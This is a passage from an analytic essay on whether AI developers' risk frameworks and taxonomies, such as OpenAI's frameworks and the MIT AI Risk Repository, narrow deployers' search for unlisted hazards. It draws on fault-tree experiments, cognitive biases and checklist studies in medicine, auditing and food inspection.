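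A narrow scope makes sense for a policy on catastrophes, but the criteria could exclude some catastrophic risks too. Coggins and colleagues object that a danger doesn't have to be measurable or new to cause severe harm. Requiring measurability is especially a problem when searching for hazards, because it favours dangers that researchers can already test for.

### Have later frameworks widened the search?

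OpenAI published another framework on 28 May 2026, mainly to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four risks:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model

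The new framework applies to much smaller disasters than the old one, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but its list of risks is not much longer. OpenAI mainly added manipulation and broadened its view of loss of control. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. In the section on identifying risks, it mentions internal research, outside experts and government agencies as sources, but sets out no procedure for finding a fifth category.

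The older Preparedness Framework is still important. OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting the older framework after a model called Astra came close to the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI still applied the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. Cyberattacks were already a listed priority, so the episode called for stronger safeguards against them but gave no particular reason to look for unlisted hazards.

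In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned a dedicated workstream to find new categories of risk, which it called "unknown unknowns". When Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 version, they found no clear commitment of this kind. OpenAI may still do such work internally, but a deployer can't tell from the framework.

Anthropic also released a new version of its framework in February 2026, too late for Stelling and colleagues to assess. Their scores describe the 2025 frameworks and may be out of date for some companies. OpenAI's later documents, though, show little sign of a wider search for risks.

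### Why the lists look alike

One reason for the similarity is that regulators have named the same risks. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, turned the Code into a template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). The template identifies the same four risks as OpenAI's newer framework and states that developers always select them for further assessment.

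The template also includes an instruction to consider risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and to select more risks using criteria such as the scale of the impact. But it defines only the four standard risks, so developers would have to define any others themselves. A busy team could easily produce a document that covers only those four.

OpenAI's framework is worded very similarly to the template. Both describe the danger from cyberattacks partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". Both organisations were drawing on the Code, so the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI copied METR.

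Developers also learn from one another. OpenAI reports that it drew on Meta's work for its five criteria for choosing priorities. The law may also discourage developers from adding risks to their lists. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Each risk that a company promises to test for is another promise it could break, so its lawyers may prefer a short list.

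Developers' lists may also agree for a more favourable reason, since experts who independently listed the ways AI could kill thousands of people might well all choose biological weapons and cyberattacks. But when developers work from the same Code, their agreement is poor evidence that their lists are complete. The four risks also offer little help with many ordinary uses of AI. An employer that uses AI to screen job applicants, for instance, needs to know about unfair discrimination, which isn't one of them.

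### Can a longer list close the gaps?

The MIT repository tries to overcome the limits of individual lists by combining them. Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risk entries from 74 documents. They found that a single framework covered an average of 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, with a range from 1 to 20. More than three quarters of the frameworks dealt with the safety and failures of AI systems, but only 7% covered risks from several AI agents interacting.

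Reading a second framework would still leave many subdomains uncovered. If each framework covered a random third of the 24 subdomains, two together would cover about 13 on average, because some would appear in both. But authors favour the same popular topics, so two frameworks would usually overlap more and cover fewer.

Slattery and colleagues built their 24 subdomains by pooling the published frameworks, so the average of 8 out of 24 may overstate how much the frameworks cover, as may other coverage figures based on pooled lists. But some frameworks deal with only one type of AI, such as language models, and were never meant to cover everything.

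The combined list also keeps growing. The 2024 version drew on 43 frameworks and contained just over 700 risks. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the December 2025 revision added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. Many of the additions may restate familiar dangers in new words, but the first version was still incomplete.

Slattery and colleagues also left out frameworks that apply to only one industry or place, to keep the repository general. A hospital that relied on it could therefore miss hazards that specialists in medical AI have already described. The repository has no information on how likely or severe each risk is, either.

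Slattery, one of the people behind the repository, worried in a 2024 article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) that decision-makers might consult incomplete overviews and "develop collective blind spots". Koessler and Schuett raise a similar concern about false completeness. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that the team said its own database might also lack some risks, either because of the researchers' biases or because the risks are specific to one field or arise from new developments.

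Even so, Slattery and colleagues recommend that organisations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews, "ensuring comprehensive risk consideration". Rao and colleagues suggest that developers use taxonomies as "cheatsheets". Such a list could help a team that would otherwise have thought of only eight subdomains, but neither group tested whether people who use one stop looking for hazards outside it.

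A team can also miss a hazard because the heading that covers it is broad. For example, an outdated page in GOV.UK Chat's database would fall under MIT's subdomain "false or misleading information". A team could test whether Claude makes up facts, tick off that subdomain and never check whether the government's own pages are up to date.

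## Do people notice what a list leaves out?

The gaps in a developer's list would matter less if readers could tell roughly how much was missing, because they would know to keep looking. Psychologists began testing whether people can tell in the 1970s. They showed people a diagram of possible faults, left whole sections out of some copies, and asked how much of the problem each section accounted for. People who saw a shorter diagram thought it covered far more of the problem than it did.

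### A car that won't start

The diagram was a fault tree, which starts from a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers draw fault trees for complex systems such as nuclear reactors. *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; reprint of a 1978 paper) used a more familiar failure, a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. These branched into more specific causes, such as lights left on. A seventh branch, "all other problems", had nothing under it.

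*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which three groups of college students saw different versions of the tree. One group of 93 saw the full tree, 29 students saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All three groups were told in the instructions that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". The students then imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many of the delays each branch had caused.

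Students who saw the full tree attributed 39.0% of the delays to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students who couldn't see those three branches should therefore have attributed the sum of the two, 46.8%, to "all other problems", but they attributed 14.0%.

| Group | Missing branches | Expected share for "all other problems" | Actual share | Part of the missing share that people moved there |
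|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People assigned the rest of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The share they gave the battery, for instance, rose from 26% of delays in the full tree to 43% in the first shortened one. Students with the full tree thought that the battery, fuel and engine together caused 53% of delays, while students who saw only those three branches put the figure at 86%.

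The mechanics averaged about 15 years in the trade. Slovic and colleagues consider them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but the mechanics accounted for 41% of the missing share, against 16% for students with the same tree. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the shortened one, so chance could explain the difference. Even if the difference is real, the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing from a diagram of their own subject.

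In a second study, the same researchers got the same result. People who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. A short hazard list could likewise lead a deployer to think failure is less likely and see little reason to keep searching.

The expected figures in the table come from the estimates of students who saw the full tree, not from garage records. Those estimates may have been wrong, and the 7.8% for "all other problems" may have been too low. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers changed with the diagram when they shouldn't have, but it doesn't show how far anyone was from the truth.

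### Rival explanations

People might give "all other problems" too little because they don't think of the missing causes. They might also trust the person who drew the tree and reasonably infer that it includes the important causes and that any others are rare. Or the headings might be ambiguous. A student who thinks of a faulty spark plug but sees no ignition branch might count it as an engine problem, so "all other problems" would get too little even though the student had forgotten nothing.

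In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate these explanations. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was, had people produce their own causes, and separately had them sort causes into categories. None of the underestimation came from credibility. Ambiguity added to it when a tree's designers couldn't make the causes and categories clear, but Russo and Kolzow identified the ease with which causes come to mind as the broader threat.

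The result for credibility may not carry over to AI, because a deployer reading 200 pages from the company that trained the model has much more reason to trust the list than a participant given a diagram by a psychologist. Ambiguity also matters differently, because a team that files an outdated government web page under "misinformation" has still found the hazard, as long as somebody writes it down.

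Experience in a field doesn't remove the bias. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, found it in managers too. They also found that asking people to add their own causes to a shortened tree reduced the bias. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

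### Do people start from equal shares?

Another explanation, proposed in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), is that people start by giving every listed category the same share, then adjust too little towards what they believe. In the full car tree, each of the seven branches would start at 1/7, so starting, ignition, mischief and "all other problems" would together start at 4/7, or 57%. When the first three are removed, four branches remain, and "all other problems" has to cover all four causes but starts at only 1/4, or 25%. The estimate for those causes would fall even if the person remembered every one.

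The paper reports five studies in support of this account. The bias was smaller in people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis also showed it. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) reports an online replication, with 603 Americans, of related experiments from 2003. In those experiments, the probabilities people gave depended on whether the wording suggested two possibilities (Sunday will or won't be the hottest day of the week) or seven (any day could be the hottest). Ding and Feldman called their replication mostly successful, with weaker effects than in the original. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

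The car figures allow a rough check on how much equal shares could explain. Suppose each answer is a mixture of an equal share and the person's real belief b, with weight w on the equal share and k branches in the tree:

answer = w/k + (1 − w)b

A belief can't be below zero, so no branch of the full tree can get less than w/7. The students gave mischief 5.1%, which means that w was at most 7 × 5.1%, or about 36%. Shortening the tree lowers the starting point for the four causes from 4/7 to 1/4, and so lowers the answer by

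w(4/7 − 1/4),

which is at most 11.5 percentage points. The actual shortfall was 46.8 − 14.0 = 32.8 points. If people gave equal shares the same weight in both trees, this explains about a third of the shortfall at most. For the mechanics, who gave mischief only 2.5%, the limit is about a quarter. Something else must explain the rest, and Russo and Kolzow's results point to what comes to mind.

The distinction matters to deployers because equal shares affect only how people divide a total. If equal shares were the whole explanation, a team could misjudge how complete a list is and still name every hazard missing from it.

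### Availability

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. It usually works, because common events are easier to remember, but news coverage or a recent conversation can make a rare event easy to recall.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many Americans died each year from various causes. The typical estimate was about 5,600 for homicide and 1,500 for diabetes. According to public health statistics, the figures were about 19,000 and 39,000, so people wrongly thought homicide killed more Americans than diabetes. Slovic and colleagues report a later count of the deaths covered by two local newspapers in alternate months of a year. One paper reported 278 deaths from homicide and none from diabetes, and the other reported 208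 and one. The count doesn't prove that the coverage caused the error, because newspapers may follow their readers' interests as well as shape them.

A deployer who has just read several chapters on cyberattacks and weapons can easily picture those dangers. A benefit claimant who gets no answer and gives up is harder to picture, so the deployer may think this is rare. The availability heuristic therefore predicts that lists most hinder the search for undramatic hazards. It also predicts that a team will stop searching early, because the remaining hazards seem few and unlikely.

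The effort of searching can mislead people too. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who produced many causes of a fault gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people who produced only a few. The first group found the task harder and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few causes remained. Further experiments found this reaction among people who knew less about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. An inexperienced team that struggles to name its twentieth unlisted hazard could wrongly conclude that the developer's list was almost complete.

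### Part-list cueing

Seeing some items of a set can make the others harder to recall, an effect psychologists call part-list cueing. Slamecka (1968), in *An Examination of Trace Storage in Free Recall*, had people learn lists of words and then gave some of them part of the list as a reminder. Those given the reminder recalled a smaller share of the remaining words than those who got none. One common explanation is that the reminder disrupts the order in which people would otherwise search their memory.

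In a deployment, the effect would apply only to hazards that staff already know. Suppose a benefits adviser knows that claimants often confuse two similar payments. After reading a list about jailbreaking and made-up facts, the adviser might not think of this, although it would have come up in an ordinary conversation about the service. Memory experiments suggest that people can often recall the omitted items once the list is gone, so the adviser might think of the confusion a day later.

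### Design fixation

Designers who have seen an example tend to copy its features, even ones they know are faulty. Jansson and Smith (1991), in *Design Fixation*, asked engineering students to design objects such as a spill-proof coffee cup. Some students saw an example that used a straw and a mouthpiece, both of which the instructions ruled out. These students still put such features in their own designs more often than students who hadn't seen the example. The two groups produced about the same number of designs.

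If the same effect occurs among deployers, they would still come up with as many ideas, but the ideas would be less varied. A team that has read about one way to jailbreak a chatbot might think of ten more and never consider how a deaf user would reach an adviser. A manager who counted the entries in the team's record would think it was thorough.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value on later estimates. In an experiment described by Chapman and Johnson (1999) in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They said whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after that year, then guessed the actual date. People whose digits were higher guessed later dates. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack note in *Anchoring effect* that anchors work even when they plainly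 contain no information about the answer. Chapman and Johnson also cite a study in which the asking price of a house affected the valuations of estate agents who had just toured it.

Chapman and Johnson argue that an anchor brings to mind whatever fits it. In an experiment that supports this, researchers asked people whether the average yearly temperature in Germany was above or below either 5°C or 20°C, and then had them identify words as quickly as they could. People who had considered 5°C were faster with words such as "snow", and those who had considered 20°C were faster with words such as "sun".

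A deployer could meet both kinds of anchor. If a developer reports 40 hazards, readers may expect the true total to be not far above 40. The content of the list may also bring similar hazards to mind at the expense of different ones. In Chapman and Johnson's experiments, asking people to think about how an item differed from the anchor reduced the anchor's effect. Asking about similarities made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking about those. Anchors had a stronger effect when people had previously listed features of the item, which is slight evidence that searching for hazards before reading the developer's list may not fully protect a deployer.

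Most of these experiments concern prices, dates and other quantities. *Understanding and valuing environmental issues* (Van Der Pligt, 1998) comes closest to hazards. It covers three studies of what the public believes causes problems such as acid rain and global warming. Availability and anchoring both had sizeable effects on how much people blamed each cause. The effects persisted over time, and attempts to correct them reduced them only slightly.

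### Where the predictions differ

Any of the four mechanisms could make a deployer miss unlisted hazards. An experiment could tell the mechanisms apart by recording what people found and when.

| Mechanism | Unlisted hazards most at risk | Sign in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Undramatic ones that are hard to picture | People stop earlier and rate unlisted hazards as rarer |
| Part-list cueing | Ones that staff already know | People name fewer from the start, and recover some after putting the list away |
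| Design fixation | Ones unlike anything on the list | People name as many hazards, but of fewer kinds |
| Anchoring | Ones unlike the list, or beyond the number it suggests | Estimates of the total follow the length of the list |

Fixation and anchoring also imply that a list can help people find unlisted hazards that resemble the listed ones. Those gains could hide losses among other hazards if an experiment counts only the total found. Suppose a deployment has 24 unlisted hazards, of which 8 resemble something on the list and 16 don't. Without the list, a team finds half of each kind, or 4 and 8. With the list, it finds 6 of the similar hazards but only 4 of the others. The total falls from 12 to 10, while the number of dissimilar hazards found falls by half. An experiment on narrowing should therefore sort hazards by how closely they resemble the list before counting them.

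### From judging probabilities to finding hazards

In the original car experiments, people divided 100 delayed trips among headings but didn't have to name any missing causes. A student who gave "all other problems" 14% might have listed half a dozen ignition faults if asked. The results are evidence about how complete a list looks to its readers, not about whether they find fewer hazards.

The most plausible link between the two is effort. Suppose a team has ten days for safety work and divides them according to where it thinks the problems are. It would spend 4.7 days on problems outside the three visible branches if it judged like the students with the full tree, but only 1.4 days if it judged like those with the shortened tree, and it would probably find fewer unlisted hazards in the shorter time. But a manager or a deadline often fixes a real team's schedule, which would weaken this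 link.

People can also name more causes of a fault while making more biased estimates. Those who produced more reasons gave "all other problems" a smaller share of the probability. Anyone who measures narrowing through probabilities alone could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a method that helps people find more causes.

Research on part-list cueing tests what people can produce, but mostly from lists they memorised in a laboratory. Brown (1968), in *Reciprocal Facilitation and Impairment of Free Recall*, tested general knowledge, which is closer to what hazard analysts draw on. People who had just studied the names of 25 American states recalled more of those states, but fewer of the other 25, than people who hadn't. Hazard lists would produce the same pattern if they narrowed what deployers look for. But hazard analysts don't rely only on memory. They can also work through a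 diagram part by part, read complaints and ask colleagues, and each of these could remind them of a hazard that a list had made them forget.

Of these tasks, the one in design fixation studies is closest to the deployer's because people have to come up with their own ideas. But a designer can reuse part of an example and still produce a working design, whereas a hazard analyst gains nothing by repeating an entry already on the list. The analyst therefore has a reason to look elsewhere, so fixation may be weaker in hazard analysis than in design.

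Deployers' knowledge could strengthen or weaken the bias. Most deployers know less about language models than mechanics know about cars, which suggests a stronger bias for hazards inside the model. But they know far more than the developer about their own customers, staff and procedures, which are the source of many unlisted hazards. The bias may be weakest for those hazards, provided that the people with this knowledge take part in the search and don't leave it to whoever read the system card.

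Everyone in the car experiment read that the categories probably weren't complete and had a branch for other problems, but they still assigned most of the missing share to the named branches. So a sentence in a system card saying that the list isn't exhaustive would probably do little by itself to correct a reader's sense of how much is missing. The car experiment didn't test whether readers then overlook hazards they would otherwise have found. That would take experiments that ask people to find things, such as the trials in which professionals use checklists.

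## Do checklists make professionals miss problems that are not listed?

Researchers have tested checklists on medical students, doctors, auditors and food inspectors. Most studies measured overall performance, and only a few separately counted what people found that was not on the list. Among those few, the clearest loss occurred with a computer program that gave its users little freedom to depart from it. An ordinary paper list seems to have done much less harm.

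### A list of 17 diagnoses

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, studied the situation closest to that of a deployer with an incomplete list. They had 90 medical students in Berlin, in the fourth year of a six-year program, diagnose six simulated patients who were short of breath. The students watched a short video of each patient, could order any of 30 tests on a computer, and gave a diagnosis when they felt ready.

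One group of 30 students only had to give a final diagnosis. Another 31 had to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The remaining 29 got the same instruction and a list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. The list contained the right answer for three of the six patients. The researchers used two versions of the list, so that each patient's illness was on only one of them. They also warned the students that the right answer might not be on it.

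| Condition | Correct final diagnosis (95% confidence interval) | Right diagnosis among those written down | Minutes per case | Confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49% (42–56%) | – | 2:59 | 59 |
| Instruction to write down alternatives | 53% (46–60%) | 69% | 3:28 | 65 |
| Same instruction, list with the right answer | 75% (66–84%) | 89% | 3:52 | 73 |
| Same instruction, list without the right answer | 43% (32–53%) | 66% | 4:20 | 68 |

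After adjustment for case difficulty, a list that included the right answer raised students' accuracy by 23 percentage points compared with no help (interval 11 to 34). A list without the right answer lowered accuracy by an estimated 3 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 9, so it is unclear whether such a list did any harm.

The students given a list were also told to write down alternatives, so comparing them with the group given only that instruction better isolates the effect of the list. Students whose list lacked the answer did 10 percentage points worse than that group, or about 7 points worse after adjustment. A rough calculation from the raw percentages, treating every case as independent, gives a range from 23 points worse to 3 points better, which suggests a real loss but does not establish one.

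The list barely narrowed what students thought of, though. Students whose list lacked the right diagnosis still wrote it down in 66% of cases, against 69% for students without a list. Most of the gap in accuracy arose later, when they had to choose one answer. A deployer can record every hazard it thinks of, so it wouldn't lose accuracy this way while searching, but it might afterwards, when it decides which hazards deserve money and attention.

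Students given the incomplete list didn't stop early either. They spent 45% longer on these cases than students without help, perhaps because the patient's symptoms didn't fit anything on the list. But they were also about 10 points more confident on the scale, although they were right no more often. People who saw the shortened car diagrams likewise overestimated how much the visible branches covered.

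These results also give an idea of how complete a list has to be before it helps on balance. If the list contains the right answer in a share c of cases, the expected change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

23c − 3(1 − c).

This is zero when c is 3/26, or about 12%. If the loss were 15 points, the worst end of the interval, the list would have to contain the answer in about 39% of cases to break even. So even a rather incomplete list can improve the total score, as in the invented deployment with 60 hazards.

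The experiment was small and designed to detect large effects. All the patients had the same main symptom and fairly typical illnesses, and experienced doctors might react differently to a list. Kämmer and colleagues still think the possible harm casts doubt on the overall benefit of such lists, since no list can include every relevant diagnosis in practice.

### Doctors with real patients

A randomised trial at the University of Iowa tested similar lists on 14 doctors and 100 patients. Seven doctors worked as usual. The other seven examined the patient, gave their diagnosis, and then read aloud from a card listing an average of 22 possible causes of the patient's main symptom. A month later, the researchers used medical records and phone calls to check whether the original diagnosis was right.

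The doctors with cards made errors in 11.2% of cases on average and the others in 17.8%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.46). Reading the card raised the number of diagnoses a doctor considered from 4.3 to 6.5. It led one doctor to correct a wrong diagnosis and none to abandon a right one. The trial was far too small to settle the matter. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 230 patients in each group to detect a fall in errors from 20% to 10%.

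The trial did not detect a benefit from lists, and it provides very little evidence about narrowing. The researchers counted all errors together, whether or not the card included the right diagnosis. The doctors had also formed their own view before they saw the card, which may have made them less likely to overlook diagnoses it left out. Before they read it, they were already considering more diagnoses than their colleagues (4.3 against 3.4), possibly because they thought harder knowing the card was coming.

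### Fraud checklists

Checklists have a worse record in auditing. Auditors, who examine companies' accounts, often use a list of warning signs of fraud, such as heavy debt or a weak board of directors. Wood's *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect* describes an early experiment, published in 1989, in which Pincus gave some auditors a questionnaire that drew their attention to possible signs of fraud. The questionnaire made no significant difference when the company had no fraud, but when there was fraud, the auditors who used it rated the risk lower than those who didn't.

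Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, got a similar result with 69 auditors and a real case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud. Auditors with a standard risk checklist again rated the risk lower. Asare and Wright also gave some auditors a standard audit programme, a ready-made plan of checks, and these auditors designed less effective plans for uncovering the fraud, measured against a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

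In Asare and Wright's experiment, auditors who rated the risk of fraud higher didn't plan better checks, but they were more inclined to consult a fraud specialist. An auditor who rates the risk lower because of a checklist may therefore be less inclined to call in someone who could spot what the checklist leaves out.

Pincus suggested two possible reasons why a list of warning signs would make fraud look less likely. Auditors with the questionnaire may have considered fewer relevant facts, or they may have looked at good and bad signs evenly while auditors without it concentrated on the bad ones. Wood proposes that the list gives auditors a picture of a typical fraudulent company, and that they then treat anything that doesn't match it as reassuring, even if it has nothing to do with fraud.

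To test this, Wood had 140 auditors, with about three years' experience on average, assess an invented publisher of college textbooks. Some read irrelevant details about the company along with the relevant facts. The irrelevant details lowered the ratings given by auditors who had a checklist more than those given by auditors who didn't. Deployers could make the same mistake. For example, a council might feel reassured that its chatbot can't write computer viruses, although this has no bearing on whether it gives residents the wrong bin collection date.

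*Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017) proposes another mechanism, in which working through a checklist of what a company must disclose can make auditors less critical. They might then accept questionable accounting methods more readily, even though the checklist contains no information about those methods. If this is right, a list could weaken the search for unlisted hazards without changing which hazards come to mind.

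None of these ratings measures how many problems people missed. An auditor could give a low rating after overlooking a warning sign that wasn't on the checklist, or after noticing every sign and giving them too little weight. The experiments are good evidence that a checklist can make professionals underrate a danger, but only indirect evidence that it narrows what they look for.

The effect may also depend on who uses the list. In an experiment described in *Cue usage in financial statement fraud risk assessments* (Seow, 2009), a decision aid made knowledgeable company directors worse at assessing fraud risk and inexperienced students better. This fits the idea that people who find more problems unaided have more to lose when a list narrows their search. A hospital with its own safety specialists might need to be more careful with a developer's list than a small firm with none.

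Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that critics have been too quick to blame checklists themselves. Much of the criticism concerns generic lists, which individual auditors used without a formal method for combining the signs into a rating. Boritz and Timoshenko expect better results from lists tailored to the client and a formula for combining the signs. But a developer writing for thousands of customers can hardly avoid a generic list, so deployers are likely to receive the kind of checklist that did badly in these experiments.

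### Counting what the aid didn't mention

Seow (2011), an auditing researcher (not the Seow who studied directors), directly tested whether people identified unlisted problems in *The effects of decision aid structural restrictiveness on decision-making outcomes*. The experiment was about internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent errors and fraud. It compared two computerised aids that prompted users to consider certain issues. One was more restrictive, meaning it forced users to adapt their way of working to the program. People who used it were less able to identify items that the program hadn't prompted.

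This is the most direct evidence of people missing unlisted items, and they missed more because of the form of the aid. The comparison was between two aids, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without one. The less restrictive program might have narrowed the search slightly, left it unchanged or widened it. For deployers, the result is a reason to be wary of software that makes them answer a developer's items one by one and gives them little opportunity to add anything else.

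People can also ignore a list. In *Identifying Auditor Stopping Rules in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, White and Harding gave 20 experienced auditors in Sydney a folder of 89 documents about a wine producer and asked them to find the significant risks. The researchers and their colleagues had identified seven in advance. Nine of the auditors also received an optional, generic checklist of 20 items.

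Auditors with the checklist found 3.2 risks on average, and those without it found 3.0. Junior auditors did worse with the checklist (2.0 against 2.8) and managers did better (4.8 against 3.2). This apparent reversal of the pattern among directors and students probably means nothing, because only one of the four managers with a checklist consulted it. Only three of the nine auditors given the checklist made real use of it, mostly at the end to see whether they had forgotten anything.

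The lack of a difference therefore shows that experienced people won't necessarily follow a checklist, but not that checklists are harmless to those who do. White and Harding point out that nobody would hold these auditors to account for their answers. At work, auditors may feel safer ticking off an official list than defending their own judgement, and so might rely on the list more.

### Food inspections in Seattle

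The largest study covered inspections of restaurants and other food businesses. Until 2005, public health inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county recorded all violations from memory. A new health code then put the items classed as critical, about half of the total, on a checklist and left the rest to memory.

Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018), in *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, used this change to compare the two halves. They examined 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors between 2001 and 2009, and kept only the 15 items whose substance had stayed the same. They also compared the same inspectors at the same businesses before and after the change, so that strict and lenient inspectors wouldn't distort the result. Their estimate of the checklist's effect was

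(change in checklist items) − (change in items left to memory).

The subtraction removes anything that affected both halves equally, such as cleaner kitchens. Ho and colleagues found that the change had no detectable effect on how often inspectors cited the checklist items relative to the items left to memory.

The result is also relevant to narrowing. Suppose a checklist raised citations of listed items from 10 to 12 per 100 inspections but drew attention away from unlisted items, so that citations of those fell from 10 to 8. The formula would give 2 − (−2) = 4. Because the gain on listed items and the loss on unlisted items add up, narrowing would widen the measured gap, but Ho and colleagues found no such gap.

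However, the comparison would not show whether the checklist made inspectors less alert to everything, because citations would then fall equally in both halves and the subtraction would cancel out the drop. The inspectors also already knew the items left to memory, which were in the health code. The study therefore tests whether a partial list makes people overlook problems they know about, as research on part-list cueing predicts. Deployers also have to find hazards that nobody has written down, which the study did not test.

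The inspectors' behaviour did change markedly when the department raised a violation from noncritical to critical. Deployers might similarly pay more attention to the hazards a developer labels severe than to the rest of the list.

### Looking for one thing and missing another

Radiologists look for the illness another doctor suspects, but they should also report anything else important in the image. They miss many of these incidental findings. In *Visual search errors are persistent in a laboratory analog*, Nartker, Alaoui-Soce and Wolfe imitated the problem with people who had no medical training. The participants memorised pictures of three particular objects, such as a certain mug, and the names of three categories, such as animals. They then looked at groups of 4 to 12 objects and reported whether any of these targets was present.

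In one of the experiments, people missed 7% of the particular objects but 35% of the objects that belonged to a category. They missed the latter because they didn't notice them while searching, not because they had forgotten the categories or couldn't recognise the objects. When a red box marked an object from one of the categories, they identified it correctly 98% of the time.

Nartker and colleagues tried several remedies. Reminding people of the categories every ten displays didn't help, and neither did asking two questions in turn, first about the particular objects and then about the categories. People spent a little over two seconds on the first question and about one on the second, and when they had found nothing by then, they finished the second search quickly. A team that works through a developer's list and then asks "anything else?" could easily rush that last question too.

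Only a full checklist reduced the errors. When participants had to click "yes" or "no" for each of the six targets on every display, they missed about 18% of the category objects, down from 30% or more. But each display took about 8.5 seconds, compared with roughly three when people answered two questions. Part of the improvement may have come from how often the category objects appeared, since people miss rare targets more often than common ones. These objects were in 18% of the displays in this experiment, compared with 10% in the earlier ones.

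The checklist named every target, so these experiments don't test whether people overlook unlisted ones. They suggest that broad headings work less well than specific items, even when people have memorized the headings.

Nartker and colleagues mention other research in which people missed a picture of a gorilla that experimenters had placed in a lung scan. The gorilla is closer to an unlisted hazard because nobody had told the participants to look for it. But they had no reason to expect a gorilla in a lung scan, whereas a deployer who looks for hazards knows that unexpected ones may exist.

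### How large could the loss be?

The studies differ too much in design for an average of their results to make sense. How much each study can contribute depends mainly on whether it measured unlisted problems separately and on what comparison it made.

| Evidence | Comparison | Result for unlisted problems |
|---|---|---|
| Kämmer and colleagues | List without the answer, or no list | No clear loss, possibly a small one |
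| Seow's 2011 experiment | More or less restrictive aid | Fewer found with the more restrictive aid |
| Ho and colleagues | Items on a checklist or left to memory | No detectable difference |
| Iowa trial | Card or usual care | Not measured separately; no clear change in errors overall |
| White and Harding | Optional checklist or none | Not measured separately; most auditors ignored the checklist |
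| Pincus, Asare and Wright, Wood | Fraud checklist or none | Not measured separately; checklist users rated fraud risk lower or let irrelevant details sway them more |
| Nartker and colleagues | Full checklist or none | No unlisted targets |

Only the diagnosis experiment gives a usable estimate of how much reading an ordinary list narrows a search. Students thought of the right diagnosis in 69% of cases without the list and 66% with an incomplete list. After adjustment, the difference was 1 percentage point, and the data are compatible with a loss of up to about 12 points. Halving the finding rate, as in the invented deployment, would have meant a fall to about 35%, far outside that range.

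In that deployment, a team without a list found 12 of the 24 unlisted hazards. A loss of 12 percentage points would reduce that to about 9, whereas the example assumed 6. A loss of 1 point would hardly be noticeable. Even the 12-point loss would be small compared with the 18 additional listed hazards the team found with the list, unless the hazards it missed were much more serious.

Kämmer and colleagues could also have missed a moderate loss. An experiment needs nearly 400 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. They had 87 cases in which the list lacked the answer, and these came from only 29 students. Their not finding a statistically significant loss is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

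The loss could be larger for deployers than for the students. The students knew that every patient had an illness, so if none of the 17 diagnoses fitted the test results, they had a reason to keep looking. A team that has dealt with every hazard on a developer's list has no similar sign that something is missing, because unlisted hazards have no visible effects until the product is in use, and the team can't be sure that any remain.

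## Which kinds of prompt widen the search?

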